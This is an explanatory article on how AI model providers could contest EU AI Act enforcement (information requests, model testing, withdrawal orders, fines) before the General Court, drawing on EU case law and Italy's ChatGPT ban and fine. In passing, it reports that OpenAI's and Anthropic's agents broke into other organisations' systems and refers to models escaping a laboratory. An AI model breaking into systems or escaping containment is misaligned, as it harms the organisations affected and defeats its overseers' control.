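Under the AI Act, passed in 2024, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can make a company restrict an AI model or withdraw it from all 27 member states, powers that the US Congress is still debating. A company that objects can sue in the EU's General Court in Luxembourg. The Commission could not enforce the Act's rules for models until 2 August 2026, so the best guide to such a lawsuit is how companies have fared in court under other EU technology laws.

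### Who enforces what

The Act distinguishes a general-purpose model, such as GPT-5.6, from the systems that companies build with it, such as ChatGPT. The Commission alone supervises the providers of general-purpose models, through its AI Office. National authorities supervise most systems.

In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, gave the AI Office exclusive power over a system if the same company or corporate group developed both the system and its model. The AI Office also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The first power doesn't cover AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In the hypothetical suspension case, the Commission would deal with the model, but a national authority would probably deal with the hospital's scan-reading system.

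The Omnibus also postponed the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. For now, national authorities can therefore enforce little more than transparency rules and bans on certain practices. Some governments are not ready to enforce even these. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission who their contact point was, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. The Commission must wait until August 2027 to enforce the rules against providers of models that were on the market before August 2025, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

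### From a request for information to a recall

The Commission usually starts by asking for documents under Article 91. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). OpenAI and Anthropic received requests after their agents broke into other organisations' systems. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to Euronews, as cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

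It is unclear whether a provider could challenge such a request in court. The August letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under the Omnibus rules for AI systems, a company doesn't have to answer a simple request, only one made by formal decision. Article 91 makes no such distinction for models. It requires the provider to "supply the information requested", and the Commission can fine a provider that doesn't. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held in 1981 that a company can challenge an act that distinctly changes its legal position. A request backed by fines arguably does that, even if it is called a simple request.

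If documents are not enough, the Commission can test the model itself under Article 92. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, but the Commission can also appoint outside experts. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026), it can demand as much access as the provider's own employees have, including to the model's weights and source code. It can also make the provider switch off logs that would record the tests. This stops the provider from training its model on the test questions, but it could leave the Commission with the only record of what its testers did.

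Under Article 93, which contains the strongest powers, the Commission can ask a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In September a Commission spokesman mentioned recalls as an option for "extreme cases" when a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can request measures to reduce a systemic risk only if its evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about that risk. Oddly, the article doesn't set this condition for withdrawing a model, which need only be "necessary and appropriate". A provider would argue that withdrawal, the harsher measure, can't require less evidence than risk reduction.

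The AI Office can also negotiate with the provider before asking for a measure. If the provider offers suitable commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Many disputes will probably end this way, and a company that volunteered a commitment will have difficulty challenging it in court.

A provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, or refuses to comply with a measure, can be fined. *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, on ai-act-law.eu, sets the maximum at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

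### What the provider can see and say

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings. The provider then has at least 21 days to submit a written reply of up to 50 pages, plus evidence. The rules don't provide for an oral hearing, which companies can request in EU competition cases.

The provider can also see the Commission's file. It receives every document that the findings mention, with business secrets blacked out. Its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally read the unredacted versions, but they can't share them with the provider's staff. An outside engineer could therefore check the tests. The provider has no right to see the Commission's internal documents, so it might have to argue over whether a tester's notes are internal. Intelligence material would raise the separate questions that the EU courts addressed in *ZZ* and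 *Kadi II*.

These rules cover fines. For other measures, Article 94 applies the safeguards in a 2019 regulation on product safety checks. The Commission must state its exact grounds and normally give the provider at least 10 working days to respond. In an urgent case, it can act first and hear the provider as soon as possible afterwards. A provider could therefore have less time to contest losing its whole European market than to contest a fine.

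The Commission's procedural rules also let it order interim measures before it opens a case, including keeping a model off the market. It needs only a prima facie finding that the provider broke the Act and an urgent risk of serious damage. This power may be open to challenge in court because Articles 93 and 101 don't mention interim measures. The Commission created it in a regulation meant to set out "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" (Article 101, as quoted by Mishcon de Reya).

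A provider could argue that only the EU's legislature can give the Commission the power to order interim measures. The Commission would cite *Camera Care* (1980), in which the Court of Justice found that the Commission had an implied power to order them in competition cases, although the legislation didn't mention one. The Commission could add that Article 93 of the AI Act already lets it have a model withdrawn.

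### Going to the General Court

All the Commission's decisions under the Act are open to review by the EU courts, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* confirms. Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) gives a company two months from notification to sue, and the court's rules add ten days. The company can rely on four grounds:

- the Commission had no power to make the decision;
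- it broke an essential procedural requirement, such as hearing the company or giving reasons;
- it broke the treaties or another rule of EU law, including the principle that a measure must be proportionate;
- it misused its powers by pursuing a purpose other than the one it stated.

The first ground could matter soon. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market, and lawyers told reporters that this places the summer's break-ins outside the Commission's powers. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the investigation as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape from a laboratory. The Commission could reply that the exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, but an accidental escape fits that phrase poorly. Its argument would be stronger if it could show that the same weaknesses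 affect models already on the market.

A lawsuit does not suspend the decision. Under Articles 278 and 279 TFEU, the company can ask the General Court's president for a stay or another interim order. The company must show an arguable case and urgency, meaning that it would suffer serious and irreparable harm before the judgment. The president then weighs the competing interests.

Lost income rarely counts as irreparable unless it threatens the company's survival, because the company can in theory sue the EU for damages. Anthropic had no such remedy against the US government, but the European remedy is often worth little. Schneider Electric, a French company, claimed about €1.7 billion after the Commission unlawfully blocked a merger, and the courts eventually awarded it €50,000.

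Even a company that shows irreparable harm may not get a decision suspended. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, Amazon had to publish a searchable archive of its advertisements. The General Court's president suspended that duty in September 2023, but the vice-president of the Court of Justice reversed the order six months later. He accepted that Amazon would probably suffer serious and irreparable harm, but thought that a suspension could delay the law's benefits for years. The Commission would use the same argument to keep a dangerous AI model offline.

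The losing side can appeal to the Court of Justice, but only on points of law. If the company wins, the decision is normally void for everyone, though the Commission can make a new one that corrects the error.

### How closely the judges look

EU judges interpret the law for themselves, but they give the Commission some latitude in complex economic and technical assessments, asking whether it made a "manifest error". In *Tetra Laval* (2005), the Court of Justice showed that this test can be demanding. The Commission had stopped Tetra Laval, which makes drinks cartons, from buying a maker of plastic-bottling machinery. It predicted that Tetra Laval would use its dominance in cartons to win customers for the machines.

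The court upheld a judgment annulling that decision. It said judges must check that the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, that it includes everything needed to assess the situation, and that it can support the conclusion. The Commission's prediction did not meet this standard because the evidence for it was too weak. In *CK Telecoms* (2023), a case about a merger of British phone networks, the court clarified that the Commission need only show that the harm it predicts is more likely than not.

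That standard would make it nearly impossible to restrict a model over an unlikely catastrophe. A case about antibiotics is probably a better guide. In 1998 the EU banned virginiamycin, which farmers fed to animals to make them grow faster, because it feared the drug would breed bacteria resistant to human medicines. The EU's own scientific committee thought the evidence did not justify a ban. Pfizer, the manufacturer, sued and lost in 2002. The court held that authorities can act before anyone has proved a danger, provided the risk has scientific support and is not purely hypothetical. They may also depart from their experts' advice if they give reasons of comparable scientific quality.

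Judges sometimes find a manifest error in the science. In 2022 the General Court annulled the classification of powdered titanium dioxide, a white pigment, as a suspected carcinogen. The central question was whether an experiment had overloaded rats' lungs with dust. The EU's experts had calculated this using the density of single particles, although the particles clump together and take up more room in the lung. The Court of Justice upheld the annulment in August 2025. The AI Office would make a similar mistake if it ignored a released model's safeguards when testing it.

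The court reviews fines more fully because it has "unlimited jurisdiction" over them, which lets it cancel, reduce or increase the amount on its own assessment. As with digital markets in Britain, a provider would therefore get something close to a merits appeal on its fine, but only a review of lawfulness on the withdrawal of its model.

### How long a case takes

The General Court takes about a year and a half to finish an average case, and large technology cases often take longer. The table includes lawsuits under the DSA and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which regulates how the largest technology companies treat rivals and customers.

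| Company and ruling | What it challenged | Time from filing to judgment | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok, July 2024 | Designation under the DMA | 8 months, on a fast track | Lost |
| Zalando, September 2025 | Designation as a very large platform under the DSA | 26 months | Lost |
| Meta and TikTok, September 2025 | Fees for DSA supervision | 19 months | Won |
| Amazon, November 2025 | Designation as a very large platform under the DSA | 28 months | Lost |
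| Google, September 2022 | €4.34 billion competition fine over Android | 47 months | Fine cut by 5 per cent |

Google's appeal took more than three and a half years longer. The Court of Justice upheld the reduced fine on 2 July 2026 (*Diritto e nuove tecnologie*, 2026), almost eight years after the Commission imposed it. A long wait matters less for a fine than for a withdrawal, because a company can usually give the Commission a bank guarantee and keep its money until the case ends.

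Meta and TikTok won because the Commission had used individual decisions to set out its method for calculating the fees, when the DSA required a more formal type of legislation. The ruling would encourage a provider to challenge the Commission's interim-measures power on similar grounds. But the court kept the fees in force for up to a year so that the Commission could adopt the same method properly. An unlawful restriction on a model might likewise stay in force for a while.

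A provider granted the fast track could hope for a judgment in about eight months. By then, the provider might have replaced the model in dispute. A ruling on a stay would come sooner, since TikTok and Amazon each received such a ruling within about three months. In an extreme emergency, the court's president can suspend a decision before the Commission has replied.

### Everyone else

Anyone other than the addressee of a Commission decision faces a much harder test. Article 263 usually requires the decision to concern them directly and individually. In *Plaumann* (1963), a German company that imported clementines challenged the Commission's refusal to let Germany lower the duty on them. The Court of Justice rejected the case because anybody could start importing clementines. To sue, the company needed some characteristic that set it apart from everyone else.

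Under this test, the more people a decision harms, the harder it is for any of them to sue. In 2021 the court applied it to families from Europe, Kenya and Fiji who wanted the EU to cut its greenhouse-gas emissions faster. It held that the legislation did not concern them individually, even though climate change affected each of them differently. A citizen who feared that an AI model would cause a catastrophe would do no better than these families, and would probably do worse than in an American court that accepts small risks as injuries. The hospital would also struggle, because withdrawing the model would affect it in the same way as the model's other customers.

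National courts offer a way around the *Plaumann* test. If a national authority banned the scan-reading system, the hospital could sue in a national court, and the judge could ask the Court of Justice what the Act means or whether an EU decision behind the ban was valid. National judges can't declare an EU decision invalid. But the Commission can have a model withdrawn without involving a national authority, which might leave the hospital with no national measure to challenge. The hospital might then have to sue its supplier for cutting off the service and wait for the supplier to cite the Commission's decision in its defence. If the developer misses the two-month deadline for challenging an EU decision directly, it can't challenge that decision through the national courts instead.

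Under Article 85, anyone can complain to an authority that somebody has broken the Act. The Commission has opened an online tool for complaints about systems that the AI Office supervises. The authority must take a complaint into account, but the Act does not entitle the complainant to a decision. EU data-protection law, by contrast, lets people go to court if an authority hasn't told them within three months what is happening with their complaint.

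Companies that build products on somebody else's model have a stronger right to complain about that model's provider. If their complaint leads the Commission to open a case, the Commission must hear their views before closing it. Judges in competition cases have accepted that a formal role like this can set a complainant apart, so it might help such a company pass the *Plaumann* test.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation from an organisation that uses a high-risk AI system to make a decision that significantly affects them, such as refusing them a job. The explanation must cover the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 gives people no such right against the regulator. The right will also have little effect before December 2027, because the rules that define high-risk systems don't apply until then.

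### ChatGPT in Italy

The most complete European example of a challenge to an AI regulator comes from data-protection law. On 20 March 2023, a fault in ChatGPT exposed some users' data. Ten days later, Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, used its emergency powers to temporarily ban OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there.

OpenAI negotiated instead of challenging the order in court. On 11 April the Garante agreed to lift the ban if the company took certain steps, and ChatGPT returned at the end of the month. OpenAI had promised to make its privacy policy easier to find and to give EU users a form for keeping their data out of training, according to IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*. The urgent order produced changes within a month, but no judge examined whether it was justified.

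The Garante continued its investigation and in December 2024 announced a €15 million fine, saying OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and had not told people enough about it (Nairametrics' *OpenAI fined 15 million euros for using personal data to train ChatGPT* (2024)). It also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month public information campaign in the Italian media.

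OpenAI sued in Rome on ten grounds, including that the Garante was the wrong authority. Filing the case automatically suspended the campaign. In March 2025 the judge suspended the fine too, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. A year later, the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision.

The judge relied on the "one-stop shop" in EU data-protection law. Under this rule, the authority in the country where a company has its main EU base normally leads any case about cross-border data processing. OpenAI had no recognised base in the EU when it launched ChatGPT, so each national authority could act. The Irish authority formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its base on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante started the penalty proceedings.

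The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended before that date. The judge disagreed, citing guidance from the EU's data-protection authorities that a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless there is already a final decision. If competence depended on whether a violation had ended, a court would have to examine the merits before it knew which authority was competent. The Garante should therefore have sent the whole case to Ireland. The judge did not consider OpenAI's other nine grounds, and so did not decide whether OpenAI trained ChatGPT lawfully.

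Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) summarises this enforcement record as "One Fine, Zero Survivors". *Establish, Then Escape?*, written by legal scholars, calls the judge's reasoning unpersuasive and warns of an enforcement gap when companies launch new products. A company could release a product from outside the EU, wait for an investigation and then set up a base in a country of its choice. The Irish authority could still pursue the case, but it would start years after the launch.

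The AI Act closes this gap for models, because the Commission supervises their providers wherever they are based. For systems, which authority is responsible can still depend on ownership. If a model developer bought the company behind a system that a national authority was investigating, power over the system could pass to the AI Office, and the new owner could argue in court, as OpenAI did, that the national authority had to stop.
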